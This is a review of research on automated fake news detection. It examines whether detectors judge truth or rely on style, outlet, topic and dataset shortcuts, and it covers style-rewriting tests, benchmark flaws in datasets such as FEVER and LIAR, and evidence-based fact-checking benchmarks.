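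The comparison slightly favors PASTEL, because its performance barely drops when it changes datasets. It never learns from the veracity labels, so it can't carry the quirks of one dataset's labels to the next. This is still an advantage for anyone who needs a detector for a new subject. On GossipCop, PASTEL scored between 0.67 and 0.69 with weights from other datasets. The closest comparison for a detector trained on outlet labels is the NELA-trained BERT's 0.600 on FakeNewsNet, although PASTEL uses a far larger model and the test articles differ.

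PASTEL's stable performance across datasets doesn't by itself show that it judges truth. Most of its questions concern tone, sourcing and presentation, and several resemble the criteria that NewsGuard's analysts apply to whole sites. These features are also proxies for truth, but they hold across more subjects than the name of a news agency does. Leite and colleagues found all 19 signs more often in misinformation than in other articles, and 12 had a statistically significant association with veracity in every dataset.

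A few questions do go beyond the text. One is whether other reputable outlets have reported the story. PASTEL has no search engine, so the model could answer this only from memory or by guessing. Llama 2's training data may well have included coverage of some of these stories. Memory of them probably isn't the main reason for PASTEL's success, because the same model averaged only 0.57 when Leite and colleagues asked it directly whether each article contained misinformation.

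PASTEL's mistakes show that it has trouble distinguishing false stories that read like careful reporting from true ones. On average it missed 32.8% of the misinformation and wrongly flagged 10.8% of the other articles. On GossipCop it missed nearly half of the misinformation. The false articles it caught showed an average of 7.6 of the 19 signs, while those it missed showed 0.9. None of the missed articles had a clickbait headline or strongly emotional language, and hardly any lacked citations.

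## Experiments that separate writing style from truth

When Xiao and Mayer altered the facts in news excerpts but kept the style, their classifier scored about 50%. Other researchers have changed the style and kept the facts. A detector that judges truth should give the same answers after the style changes, so a drop in accuracy is evidence that it relied on style.

### Rewriting articles in another outlet's style

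*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) tested 13 detectors on articles whose style had been changed. GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT, rewrote false test articles in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. Ten detectors had been trained on unaltered articles. The other three were general-purpose language models that were given only the article and asked whether it was real or fake.

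The articles came from LUN, which has outlet labels, and from PolitiFact and GossipCop, the two parts of FakeNewsNet, whose labels come from verdicts on individual stories. On LUN, "true" therefore means only that an article came from a trusted outlet. Each set had equal numbers of true and false articles, so guessing would give an F1 of about 50 out of 100. RoBERTa's scores fell on all three:

| Dataset | Source of labels | F1, original articles | F1, rewritten articles | Drop | Share of its lead over guessing that it lost |
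|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | Outlets | 82.12 | 52.47 | 29.65 | 92% |
| PolitiFact | Story verdicts | 87.40 | 76.17 | 11.23 | 30% |
| GossipCop | Story verdicts | 74.05 | 71.00 | 3.05 | 13% |

On LUN, where each story takes its label from its outlet, the rewriting removed nearly everything RoBERTa had learned. On stories that someone had checked, RoBERTa kept most of its skill. The other nine trained detectors also lost the most on LUN and the least on GossipCop. One would expect this pattern if outlet labels teach a classifier to recognise style.

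Two of the three untrained models lost less on LUN than on PolitiFact. GPT-3.5, used as a detector, lost 20 points on LUN and 27 on PolitiFact, and its sister model InstructGPT lost 11 and 21. Only Llama 2 lost the most on LUN, and its 38-point fall was the largest in the study. If GPT-3.5 had simply mangled the LUN articles more than the others, all three models should have lost the most there, so training on LUN's labels probably does account for much of the damage to the trained detectors. But the untrained models also lost a lot without ever having seen these labels, so they must have picked up some association between tabloid prose and falsehood elsewhere.

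The datasets differ in other ways that could produce the same order. GossipCop consists of celebrity news, much of which already reads like a tabloid, so a National Enquirer rewrite may change it less. A third of LUN's unreliable articles are satire, which has a distinctive style. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles. A cleaner experiment would attach both kinds of label to the same articles and train one detector on each kind.

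### What else the rewriting changes

All the rewritten articles came from GPT-3.5, which has its own style, so a detector might react to that style instead of the imitation of CNN or the National Enquirer. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) supports this concern by citing Su and colleagues, who found in 2023 that detectors tend to label true news as fake after a language model has paraphrased it.

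In another of Wu and colleagues' test sets, the false articles were the same CNN imitations, but GPT-3.5 rewrote the true articles in the style of The Sun, a British tabloid. RoBERTa scored 68.3 on LUN, compared with 52.5 when the true articles imitated the National Enquirer. GPT-3.5 wrote both sets, so its general habits can't explain the difference. Replacing CNN with The New York Times changed the score by only about one point. More than half of RoBERTa's drop on LUN therefore depended on which tabloid the true articles imitated. Much of the attack's effect comes from making true news look disreputable, although people usually describe it as a way to disguise false news.

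*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) also found that changing an article's style can make models worse at detecting fake news. It tested three small open models, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, without training them for the task. In one comparison, Singh and colleagues gave true and false articles the same tone. Objective and neutral rewrites had little effect on accuracy, apart from a slight increase on GossipCop. Sensational and emotional rewrites cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. The researchers suggest that an alarmist tone makes any article read like fake news.

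Singh and colleagues also ran the models on Wu and colleagues' test sets. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell below 50% on the most damaging test set. Llama 3's accuracy on LUN fell from 87% to 37%, while its confidence stayed about the same. A model that had lost the ability to tell true from false would have scored about 50%, so a score of 37% suggests that the tone was misleading it, although Singh and colleagues don't report how the errors divided between true and false articles. They also acknowledge that sensational rewrites may be so unusual that a model would do worse on any task with them, such as identifying an article's topic, but they did not test this.

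Rewriting can also change what an article asserts, which is a more basic problem. A language model asked to imitate the National Enquirer may exaggerate or add details. If this makes a true story false, a detector that labels it "fake" is right, but the experiment counts that as an error. Wu and colleagues checked whether rewrites kept the central claim, but only for rewrites in an objective tone. GPT-3.5 judged that the original supported the rewrite's central claim, or that the rewrite supported the original's, in 86% to 89% of cases. Wu and colleagues report no such check for the tabloid imitations, where invention is probably more common.

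Toning an article down can also make it less false. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the headline of a fake story said police had "BUSTED" a daughter of Barack Obama, although the text said she left a party before they arrived. GPT-3.5's sober version has a headline about her activities raising concerns, which removes the claim of an arrest, the article's plainest falsehood.

Length may matter as well. Wu and colleagues capped the rewrites they made for training at 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, which would shorten many news articles. Rewriting mostly leaves the topic unchanged, so a detector that relies on topic will keep its score. RoBERTa's small drop in score on GossipCop therefore doesn't show that it was judging whether the stories were true, since it may have learned which celebrities attract false rumours.

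### Training a detector to ignore style

Wu and colleagues also built a detector, SheepDog, that is meant to give the same answer however an article is written. Its training works as follows:

1. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one sober version ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and one lurid version ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational").
2. RoBERTa estimates the probability that each of the three versions is fake.
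3. One penalty, L(news), grows when the prediction for the original article disagrees with its label.
4. Another, L(style), grows when the predictions for the two rewrites differ from the prediction for the original.
5. A third, L(attr), concerns four possible faults: a lack of credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, and inconsistency with reputable sources. GPT-3.5 picks the faults that apply to each fake training article, and RoBERTa learns to predict them. True articles automatically have none.

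Training minimises the sum of the three penalties. The style penalty is

L(style) = ½ × [KL(sober, original) + KL(lurid, original)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero when they match and increases as they move apart.

On the rewritten LUN articles, SheepDog scored 85.6, compared with RoBERTa's 52.5. The gains were smaller on PolitiFact (81.0 against 76.2) and GossipCop (74.5 against 71.0), where RoBERTa's score had dropped less. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on rewrites. Without them, SheepDog scored 53.3 on LUN, while removing the list of faults lowered its score by less than a point.

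The wording of the rewriting instruction made a surprising difference. SheepDog scored about 86 on LUN when all the lurid versions were "sensational", but about 77 when they were all "emotionally triggering". "Sensational" is presumably closer to how GPT-3.5 imitates the National Enquirer, so the defence seems to work best against an attack that resembles its training. SheepDog still scored 81.9 when Llama 2 produced the training rewrites, so the defence doesn't depend on using the same rewriting model as the attack.

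SheepDog also outscored RoBERTa on LUN articles that nobody had rewritten, 93.0 to 82.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to new outlets in the test set, whose house styles would confuse an ordinary detector. But elsewhere they describe the split as random, which would put the same outlets in the training and test sets. RoBERTa's fairly modest score is more consistent with the test outlets being new, since LUN has so few outlets that a random split should be easy. If they were new, varying the style of training articles is a promising way to help classifiers with unseen outlets without collecting articles from more outlets.

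### Why ignoring style is not enough

A program that labels every article fake is unaffected by style, but it can't tell true articles from false ones. SheepDog avoids this because it is also trained to predict the labels, but it can do that with any feature that survives rewriting, including topic, the people mentioned and the kinds of claims an article makes. LUN's labels are still assigned by outlet, so SheepDog's score of 93.0 shows that it is good at identifying the kind of outlet an article came from while relying less on style.

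Wu and colleagues describe a fake LUN article which claimed that cannabis oil cures cancer. RoBERTa labelled the original fake but two rewritten versions real, while SheepDog labelled all three fake. SheepDog may have detected the false medical claim, or it may have learned to flag articles about alternative cures, which some unreliable sites publish in large numbers. Testing it on an accurate article explaining that cannabis oil does not cure cancer could distinguish these explanations, because a detector that relied on topic would flag that article too.

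In the earlier council vote example, SheepDog's style penalty trains it to give the same answer to every version of "the council voted to close the library", and to do likewise for "the council voted to expand the library". The penalty doesn't train it to give the two claims different answers. Only a test that changes the facts, like Xiao and Mayer's, can show whether a detector responds to them, and Wu and colleagues' experiments don't include one.

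### Reversing a cue between training and testing

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how readily detectors learn a shortcut when one is available. They had Llama 3 rewrite each text in two ways, for example formally and informally. In training, they always paired each label with the same tone, such as fake with formal and true with informal. In the test, they reversed the pairing. A detector that judged veracity would score about the same as before, while one that relied only on tone would get every answer wrong.

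DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, normally averaged 80.2% across 16 datasets, but it averaged 6.7% with the tone reversed, 6.4% with simple and complex vocabulary reversed, and 19.2% with positive and negative sentiment reversed. Three detectors designed to resist bias did little better, and none scored above 17% on any of the reversed tests. After training on the sentiment version, DeBERTa also classified sentiment in unrelated texts better, by up to 26.7%, although its training labels concerned only misinformation.

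This is a harsh test, because the planted cue predicts the training labels perfectly and nothing in training favors another cue. It shows what detectors will learn if the data allows it, but gives less evidence of how often real data does. LUN's original training set is close to this situation, however, because each untrustworthy class comes from a single outlet, which makes house style about as reliable a cue as the planted tone.

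In a more realistic test, Wan and colleagues also used cues that already existed in the datasets. They sorted texts into subjective and neutral, then chose articles so that the link between subjectivity and falsehood in the training set was reversed in the test set. DeBERTa's accuracy fell on eight of the 16 datasets, stayed the same on five and rose on three. On PolitiFact it fell from 92.9% to 85.7%, and on GossipCop from 82.5% to 70.0%. These losses are real but much smaller, and they are imprecise because the test sets seem to have been tiny. On one dataset the scores were 46.7% and 0%, which is what 7 and 0 correct answers out of 15 would give.

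Wan and colleagues report that prompted language models, with no training on the task, were robust to planted cues. Mistral averaged 53.9% normally and 54.3% with the tone reversed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that isn't trained on the task can't learn the planted pairing, and a score of 53.9% has little room to fall. Such models were far from robust in the experiments by Wu and Singh and their colleagues, where rewriting exploited associations the models already had.

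As a remedy, Wan and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase, summarise or neutralise every training and test text before giving it to the detector. Paraphrasing raised DeBERTa's average from 6.7% to 52.5% when the tone was reversed, which is still close to guessing.

### Statements in which only a fact changes

Wan and colleagues also built two datasets, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, to remove the cues that human authors leave behind. They took questions and correct answers from existing collections and used Llama 3 to write a plausible wrong answer to each question. They then used rules to turn the question and each answer into a statement, and a grammar program to clean up the result. For example, one question and its correct answer became "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972." The false version differs only in the answer.

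The detectors did only slightly better than guessing on these statements. Their performance was up to 39.8% lower than on AntiVax, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, but the two kinds of text are quite different, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the AntiVax score came from style. The near-chance results are more informative, because they show that detectors which do well on ordinary benchmarks can't reliably tell a true statement from a false one.

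A detector like BERT was very unlikely to learn this task from the labels, because learning that a statement about the moon is true doesn't help it judge a statement about who won an election. It would need to have the second answer stored already. The datasets therefore test stored knowledge more than anything training can teach. They do contain some other cues, because a language model wrote the false answers while the true ones came from the original collections, but this difference evidently didn't help the detectors much.

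### One language model writing both

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) removed the difference in authorship between true and false text by having one model write both. The researchers gave a CNN article and a question about it to Grover, a language model trained on news, and added Grover's answer to the end of the article. The 29% of answers that made no sense were discarded, and people labelled the rest as true or false. In one false answer, Grover attributed an appeal for dialogue by Argentina's president to one of her opponents.

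In this set-up, a malicious user keeps the model's false answers and a responsible user keeps the true ones. The model writes the same way for both, and no liar's nerves or motives can affect the wording, so any difference in style would have to come from falsehood itself.

The detector, built on Grover and trained on examples of these answers, was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Part of that success came from the way the dataset was made. An answer counted as false if it contained even one false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. The detector's accuracy fell to 62% on false answers of up to ten words. It could also see the rest of the article, so it may have noticed that some answers didn't fit the story.

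The same kind of detector reached 83% at telling Grover's answers from human ones, so it was better at recognising who wrote a sentence than whether the sentence was true. Schuster and colleagues also asked two volunteers to judge about 100 examples. The volunteer who saw only the text scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector, while the one who could look things up scored 0.84. With one person in each condition, the result is only suggestive, but it may mean that detectors need outside evidence more than a closer reading of the text.

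In a second experiment, Schuster and colleagues tried to make New York Times articles false by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and inserting it in others, keeping the total number of these words the same. The detector was right 53% of the time when an article had two such changes, and only 65% of the time when it had ten. Some of the altered articles may not have been false, however. Among the ones that human readers had missed, the added negation changed the meaning in only 60%.

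These experiments used models from 2019. Current systems write far better, with fewer of the crude mistakes that made Grover's text detectable, so style is probably less useful now. Current systems also make a better fact-checker possible, but it would rely on knowledge rather than style.

### Partisan writing and false stories

Human authors might still leave traces when they write something false. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) looked for these traces in the 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed's journalists had checked. The articles came from three mainstream, three extremely left-wing and three extremely right-wing outlets. Their classifier used features such as short sequences of letters, common words, parts of speech, readability scores and the proportion of quoted text. They always tested it on outlets absent from its training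 data.

It could distinguish extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones fairly well, with an F1 of 0.78. Left-wing and right-wing articles resembled each other more than either resembled the mainstream. A classifier trained without left-wing articles still recognised 74% of them as partisan.

Potthast and colleagues then tried to separate false articles from true ones within the partisan outlets. Their best F1 for false articles was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 they would have scored by calling every article false.

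Together, the two results show how a style detector can appear to detect fake news. BuzzFeed's journalists rated 299 of the articles mostly false or a mixture of true and false, and 97% of these came from partisan outlets. The partisan classifier flags 89% of partisan articles and 38% of mainstream ones. If it flags true and false articles from the same kind of outlet at the same rate, it would catch about 262 of the 299 false articles, or 88%, without any ability to tell whether a story is true. It would also flag 714 of the 1,264 true ones, so only 27% of its warnings would be right. This recall of 88% and precision of 27% are close to the 91% and 30% in the two-outlet example.

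The negative result rests on only 749 partisan articles from six outlets and a classifier whose features were simple by today's standards. About 70% of the "false" articles were mixtures of true and false. BuzzFeed's guidelines counted an article as a mixture if its headline was false but its text was largely accurate, so the text of such an article contained little falsehood to detect. The classifier might have scored better with a larger set of outright fabrications.

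### A reporter who made things up

After the reporter Jayson Blair resigned in May 2003, The New York Times investigated his recent work and found that he had fabricated or plagiarised dozens of articles. *The Language of Fake News* (Grieve and Woodfield, 2023) compared 36 of these with 28 of his articles from the same six months that the investigation had not faulted. The comparison holds the writer, the outlet and the period constant. An outlet label could not separate the two groups, because it would mark all 64 articles as reliable.

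They measured 49 grammatical features and compared the true and fabricated articles using Cliff's delta. To calculate it for word length, one pairs every true article with every fabricated one, then takes the share of pairs in which the true article has longer words minus the share in which the fabricated one does. The result is 0 if the two shares are equal, and 1 or −1 if the two groups don't overlap.

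The value for word length was 0.56, the largest in the study. A randomly chosen true article would therefore have longer words on average than a randomly chosen fabricated one about 78% of the time, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.78. Blair's true articles also had more nouns, about 32 per 100 words compared with 30. His fabrications had more pronouns, present-tense verbs and emphatic words. Of the 49 features, 28 differed by more than 0.147, a conventional threshold for a small effect. Grieve and Woodfield conclude that Blair wrote more densely, and with more conviction, when he was telling the truth.

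A plausible reason for this is that a reporter who attended a hearing has names, titles and documents to put in the article, while one who did not has to fill the space with something else. A related idea in forensic psychology, the Undeutsch hypothesis, holds that accounts of real experiences differ in content and quality from accounts of imagined ones.

The threshold is very lenient for so few articles, though. With groups of 36 and 28 articles, the standard error of Cliff's delta is about 0.147 if there is no real difference, the same as the threshold. About a third of the features, 15 or 16, would then pass by chance. In the Blair comparison, 28 features passed, and eight reached 0.30, where chance would produce about two. So there was probably a real difference between the groups. Grieve and Woodfield used no significance tests because they had every article that met their criteria.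 That is reasonable for describing how Blair's articles differed, but it doesn't establish that lying caused the difference.

The main alternative explanation is subject matter. All 13 of the articles about soldiers, their families and the Iraq war were fabricated, and such stories contain more pronouns and fewer legal terms than court reports. Grieve and Woodfield therefore repeated the comparison on 45 articles about the Washington sniper attacks, 25 true and 20 fabricated. Half of the 28 differences remained above the threshold, including nine of the ten largest, and every feature still differed in the same direction. This is good evidence that subject matter doesn't explain all the differences, but some confounding remains, because Blair's sniper coverage became less reliable over time while the story moved from arrests to court hearings.

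### How far a style of lying could help

The best argument for using style to detect falsehood starts with people who know that what they are writing is untrue. Blair's articles suggest that making things up can affect a writer's grammar, even under a careful newspaper's house rules. Schuster and colleagues doubt that style can reveal machine-written falsehood, but they accept earlier findings that people write differently when they lie. Leite and colleagues' results also support the argument, since 12 of their 19 signs of poor credibility were associated with falsehood in every dataset they tried. A classifier that detects such signs is using information about whether a text is true, even if it never checks a fact.

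However, Grieve and Woodfield defined fake news by the intention to deceive, so their results concern honesty more than truth. A detector that recognizes a style of lying can't catch honest mistakes. They also point out that a study of one reporter can't show whether others lie in the same way. Ideally, a detector would compare a suspicious article with honest work by the same person, but for an anonymous post or a new website there is often none.

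Even where the signal exists, it may be too weak to show which articles are false. Suppose a newspaper screened 1,000 articles, 30 of them fabricated, using a measure as accurate as word length was for Blair's articles (AUROC 0.78). A cut-off that caught 70% of the fabrications (21 articles) would also flag about 30% of the honest articles (291), so only about one warning in 15 would be right. An editor could still use the measure to choose which articles to check first.

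Language models further weaken the link between style and truth. A liar can use a model to rewrite a false article in a neutral tone for a few cents, and an honest reporter may use the same model to polish a true one. Both articles will then share much of the model's style.

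## Whether claim-level benchmarks avoid the problem

When fact-checkers judge each statement separately, two statements from the same outlet can get different labels, so recognising the outlet is no longer enough to predict the label. But dataset creators still have to decide which statements to check, where to find true ones and, in some datasets, how to write false ones. If those decisions put certain names, dates or phrases mostly under one label, a classifier can learn to rely on them instead of on whether the statement is true.

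### Two tests for shortcuts

*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) collects 75 datasets with about 121 million items in total. It looks closely at 36 datasets of claims, which are texts of one or two sentences, and nine datasets of longer texts, mostly news articles.

The keyword test takes the 40 most frequent words in a dataset, after removing function words such as "the". A random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, tries to predict "true" or "false" from those words alone. The date test instead uses only the date of each item or, for tweets, the first three digits of the ID, which depend on when the tweet was posted. Guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 50 out of 100. A much higher score means the labels correlate with a subject or a collection period.

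Six of the 26 claim datasets that could be tested for keywords failed, as did six of the eight article datasets. Seven of 15 claim datasets and three of four article datasets failed the test for dates.

| Dataset | Keyword score | Date score |
|---|---|---|
| IFND (claims) | 82.2 | not tested |
| MM-COVID (claims) | 77.1 | not tested |
| TruthSeeker2023 (claims) | 66.8 | not tested |
| Twitter16 (claims) | 66.4 | 95.9 |
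| Twitter15 (claims) | 62.2 | 85.6 |
| CoAID (claims) | 60.9 | 48.3 (passed) |
| Rumors (claims) | 45.6 (passed) | 74.2 |
| MediaEval (claims) | not tested | 72.2 |
| ClaimsKG (claims) | 44.0 (passed) | 62.3 |
| FibVID (claims) | 53.3 (passed) | 62.2 |
| X-Fact (claims) | 45.8 (passed) | 61.5 |
| BanFakeNews (articles) | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| ISOT (articles) | 91.8 | 87.7 |
| TI-CNN (articles) | 89.1 | 78.1 |
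| BenjaminPoliticalNews (articles) | 72.2 | not tested |
| Celebrity (articles) | 64.0 | not tested |
| CT-FAN (articles) | 62.2 | not tested |

In TruthSeeker2023, all 2,584 statements that mention "Harris" are labeled false, as are all but 44 of the 10,664 that mention "Biden". Of the statements that mention "Trump", 63% are labeled true. A classifier trained on this dataset would label almost any statement about Joe Biden false.

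Most labels in CoAID, a dataset of COVID-19 claims, are based on the outlet that published the item. Experts judged the false items, but the true items, which make up 93% of the total, were labeled according to their source.

*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) traces a flaw in Twitter15 and Twitter16 to how the datasets were built. Their creators took a fact-checked event, searched for tweets containing its keywords and gave every tweet the event's label. Twitter15 has 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. A random split puts some of these tweets in the training set and some in the test set. When Wu and Hooi tested on events absent from the training data, the best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. Random guessing among its four classes would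 give about 25%.

Verhoeven and colleagues saw no such fall when they tested classifiers trained on outlet labels on a new event. This is probably because reliable and unreliable outlets both cover big events, so knowing the event does little to help predict the label, whereas in Twitter15 and Twitter16 the event completely determines it.

Passing the keyword test is weak evidence that a dataset is sound. FEVER and LIAR, two of the most widely used claim datasets, both passed, with scores of 41.3 and 39.5. Of the claims labeled true or false, about 70.4% in FEVER and 65.2% in LIAR are true, so labeling every claim true would give the same scores. The random forest apparently did this. The 40 common words didn't help it distinguish true claims from false ones, but both datasets contain other kinds of shortcuts.

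### Speakers' records in LIAR

Each of LIAR's 12,836 statements has its own verdict from a PolitiFact editor. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017), which introduced the dataset, also included details about the speakers, such as how PolitiFact had rated each one's statements. Mitt Romney had 19 rated "pants on fire", 32 "false", 34 "barely true", 58 "half true" and 33 "mostly true". Guessing "half true" for all 176 would be right 33% of the time. Across the dataset, Wang's best text-only classifier was right 27.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common label.

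The counts can also reveal the answer, because they include the statement that the classifier has to judge. If PolitiFact has rated a speaker only once, a 1 under "false" means the statement is false, and five zeros mean it is true, since the record has no count for "true". Wang warns researchers to subtract the current statement before using the counts.

Adding the record didn't help Wang's classifier, which scored 24.1% with it. Later systems gained a lot from information about speakers. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) lists one whose accuracy rose from 25.5% to 41.5% with all the speaker details, and another that reached 45.7% with a larger file of speakers' ratings. Some of this gain could come from the leak, if the developers did not subtract the current statement from the speaker's record.

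A speaker's record is still a form of reputation, but a person's instead of an outlet's. It can't show which of Romney's statements were false. The record is also biased, as *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) points out, because PolitiFact doesn't choose statements at random. A politician may make many uncontroversial true statements that nobody checks and a few controversial false ones that PolitiFact checks. The study therefore used only the statements themselves.

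After removing the event shortcut from the Twitter datasets, Wu and Hooi built a detector that combines each tweet with other posts by the same account. Its accuracy beat the best competing method's by 14% on average. The posts from most accounts in Twitter15 all have the same label, so a good part of this improvement probably comes from learning which accounts are credible.

### Telltale phrases in FEVER

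FEVER contains 185,445 claims, which crowd workers wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system must decide whether the evidence it is given supports a claim, refutes it or isn't enough to tell. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. The model was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and was only about eight points behind a leading system that used the evidence.

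The crowd workers often made a claim false by negating it. In the training data, 83% of uses of "did not" and 90% of uses of "yet to" were in refuted claims. The keyword test by Thibault and colleagues could easily miss this, because it looks at single words and because lists of function words usually include "not".

BERT was also trained on Wikipedia before it was trained on FEVER, so some of its accuracy might have come from facts in Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training a simpler model twice, once with word representations learned from other text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of its accuracy came from the wording of the claims.

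They then built a test in which the claim alone is useless. For each pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that states a contrary fact, and combined the two in every possible way:

| Claim | Evidence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Biography calling him English | Supports |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Altered biography calling him American | Supports |
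| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Altered biography calling him American | Refutes |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Biography calling him English | Refutes |

Each claim and each piece of evidence appears in one supported pair and one refuted pair, so a system that reads only the claim or only the evidence can't do better than 50%. The full test has 956 claim-evidence pairs, built from 239 original pairs. On this test, the accuracy of BERT with access to the evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and that of the leading system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

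To reduce the bias, Schuster and colleagues gave more weight in training to claims that contain a telltale phrase but don't have the label it usually signals, such as supported claims with "did not". This raised BERT's score on the new test only to 61.6%. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists scores of about 57% to 66% for other methods of removing the bias.

The models did make some use of the evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), adding evidence raised RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER's ordinary data from 61.5% to 88.9%. But on two datasets of naturally occurring claims, MultiFC and LIAR-Plus, RoBERTa did better with the claim alone. The study attributes this to the accompanying text, which isn't real evidence in either dataset.

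*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) advises developers of fake news detectors not to test on FEVER alone. It also describes a follow-up dataset, VitaminC, which pairs a claim with two similarly worded pieces of evidence, one supporting it and one contradicting it.

The symmetric test measures whether a system's verdicts match the evidence it is given, not whether they are true. Tim Roth is English, but a system given the altered biography gets a point for accepting that he is American. A model that relied on stored knowledge instead would lose that point, so some of the drop in score may reflect that knowledge as well as telltale phrases.

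### Celebrity names in FakeNewsNet

FakeNewsNet's labels come from verdicts on individual stories, mostly from GossipCop, and classifiers trained on it transferred badly to other datasets. Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on only the words in FakeNewsNet's headlines. The model was about 78% accurate, while a BERT model that read the headline and the whole article reached only 81%.

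The words most strongly associated with unreliable stories included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while words such as "season", "awards" and "2018" were associated with reliable ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how the stories were selected. Fact-checkers investigate rumours, and most of the false stories they find have clickbait headlines about celebrities, while the reliable stories cover a wider range of subjects. A classifier can therefore learn to flag headlines that mention Brad Pitt without learning to tell whether they are true.

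If Zhou and colleagues kept FakeNewsNet's usual mix of articles, labeling every article real would be about 75% accurate, so both scores may be even less impressive than they look.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. FakeNewsNet used Google to find the article behind each verdict, and the search sometimes returned the wrong one. For example, one article labelled unreliable collects celebrities' reactions to a terrorist attack in New York and shows the tweet behind each reaction, so the verdict was probably about something else.

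### Claims too vague to judge

Shortcuts matter more when the intended task is impossible. Thibault and colleagues asked eight people to read 1,230 claims from 29 datasets and decide whether each contained enough information to judge. They counted a claim about a law on going running during Spain's state of alarm as checkable because a web search could identify the law, but not a claim that COVID-19 cases were rising only because of more testing, since it gave no place or date.

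All eight annotators, and an AI model given the same task, found that at least half of the claims could not be judged without a search. That result pools all 29 datasets, and some were much better than others. Even with a search, only five datasets (FEVER, FEVEROUS, HoVer, FaVIQ and Climate-Fever) reached the team's threshold of 75% checkable claims, and LIAR did not. Pairs of annotators agreed on 76.9% of the claims they both read, so the exact shares are uncertain.

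The problem may be worse than "at least half" suggests. Under the instructions, a claim counted as checkable without a search if it was specific enough. One example compared two universities' scores at a 1947 swimming championship. That claim is clear, but few people or models would know whether it is true without looking it up.

A classifier that scores well on claims with missing context must be relying on something other than that context, such as luck, a memorized fact-check or a shortcut. Training it on more such claims will mainly improve its use of the shortcut.

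Thibault and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4 did with and without web search, using a version from January 2024. These are some of its F1 scores:

| Dataset | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| IFND | 42.0 | 56.5 |
| Snopes Fact-news | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| HoVer | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| LIAR-New | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| FEVER | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| LIAR | 50.7 | 44.8 |
| Twitter16 | 55.8 | 49.2 |
| Rumors | 80.7 | 69.5 |
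| PubHealthTab | 49.3 | 30.8 |

Search raised the score on 14 of the 24 datasets and lowered it on 10. On average, it lowered GPT-4's score by 0.4 points, which is surprising if half the claims can't be judged without it. One possible reason is that GPT-4's training text already included many of the claims and their verdicts. On the Snopes dataset, search may have had an unfair advantage because it could find the fact-checks that supplied the labels.

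A more basic reason is that many of the "errors" were reasonable answers. Two annotators read the search system's explanations. Among 100 answers that disagreed with LIAR-New's labels, they agreed that 55 were valid and 30 were not. On FEVER, they agreed that 38 were valid and 34 were not. In one case, GPT-4 objected to the claim "Vietnam is a place" because Vietnam is a country. In another, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it accompanied a fake video, but the dataset left out the video and the statement was true on its own. GPT-4's scores are therefore too low, and a gap of a few points between two systems on these datasets is very weak evidence that one is better.

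### Checking a claim against evidence

A system that looks things up can in principle avoid all of these shortcuts. The usual method has four steps:

1. Find the claim. The system, or a person, picks out a statement that makes sense by itself, with the people, place and date filled in.
2. Retrieve evidence. The system turns the claim into questions and searches for texts that answer them.
3. Compare. It checks each answer against the claim.
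4. Decide. It gives a verdict, usually with a written justification.

The best-known benchmark for this is AVeriTeC, which Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. It uses real claims that fact-checkers have investigated. Systems could reach the right verdict on FEVER without evidence, so AVeriTeC gives credit for a correct verdict only if the system also retrieved enough of the evidence that human annotators found.

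*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 33.17%. The runner-up, described in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), scored 27.1%, and the organisers' baseline scored 20.2%. The competition focused on efficient systems with open weights, so these were not the strongest systems possible at the time.

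The ranking depends heavily on how the organisers compare evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes the winning system and also reports scores under the older method, which relied more on matching words. Under that method, the baseline came first with 0.50 and the winner scored 0.41. The newer method uses a language model to judge whether two pieces of evidence contain the same information, which seems closer to what matters.

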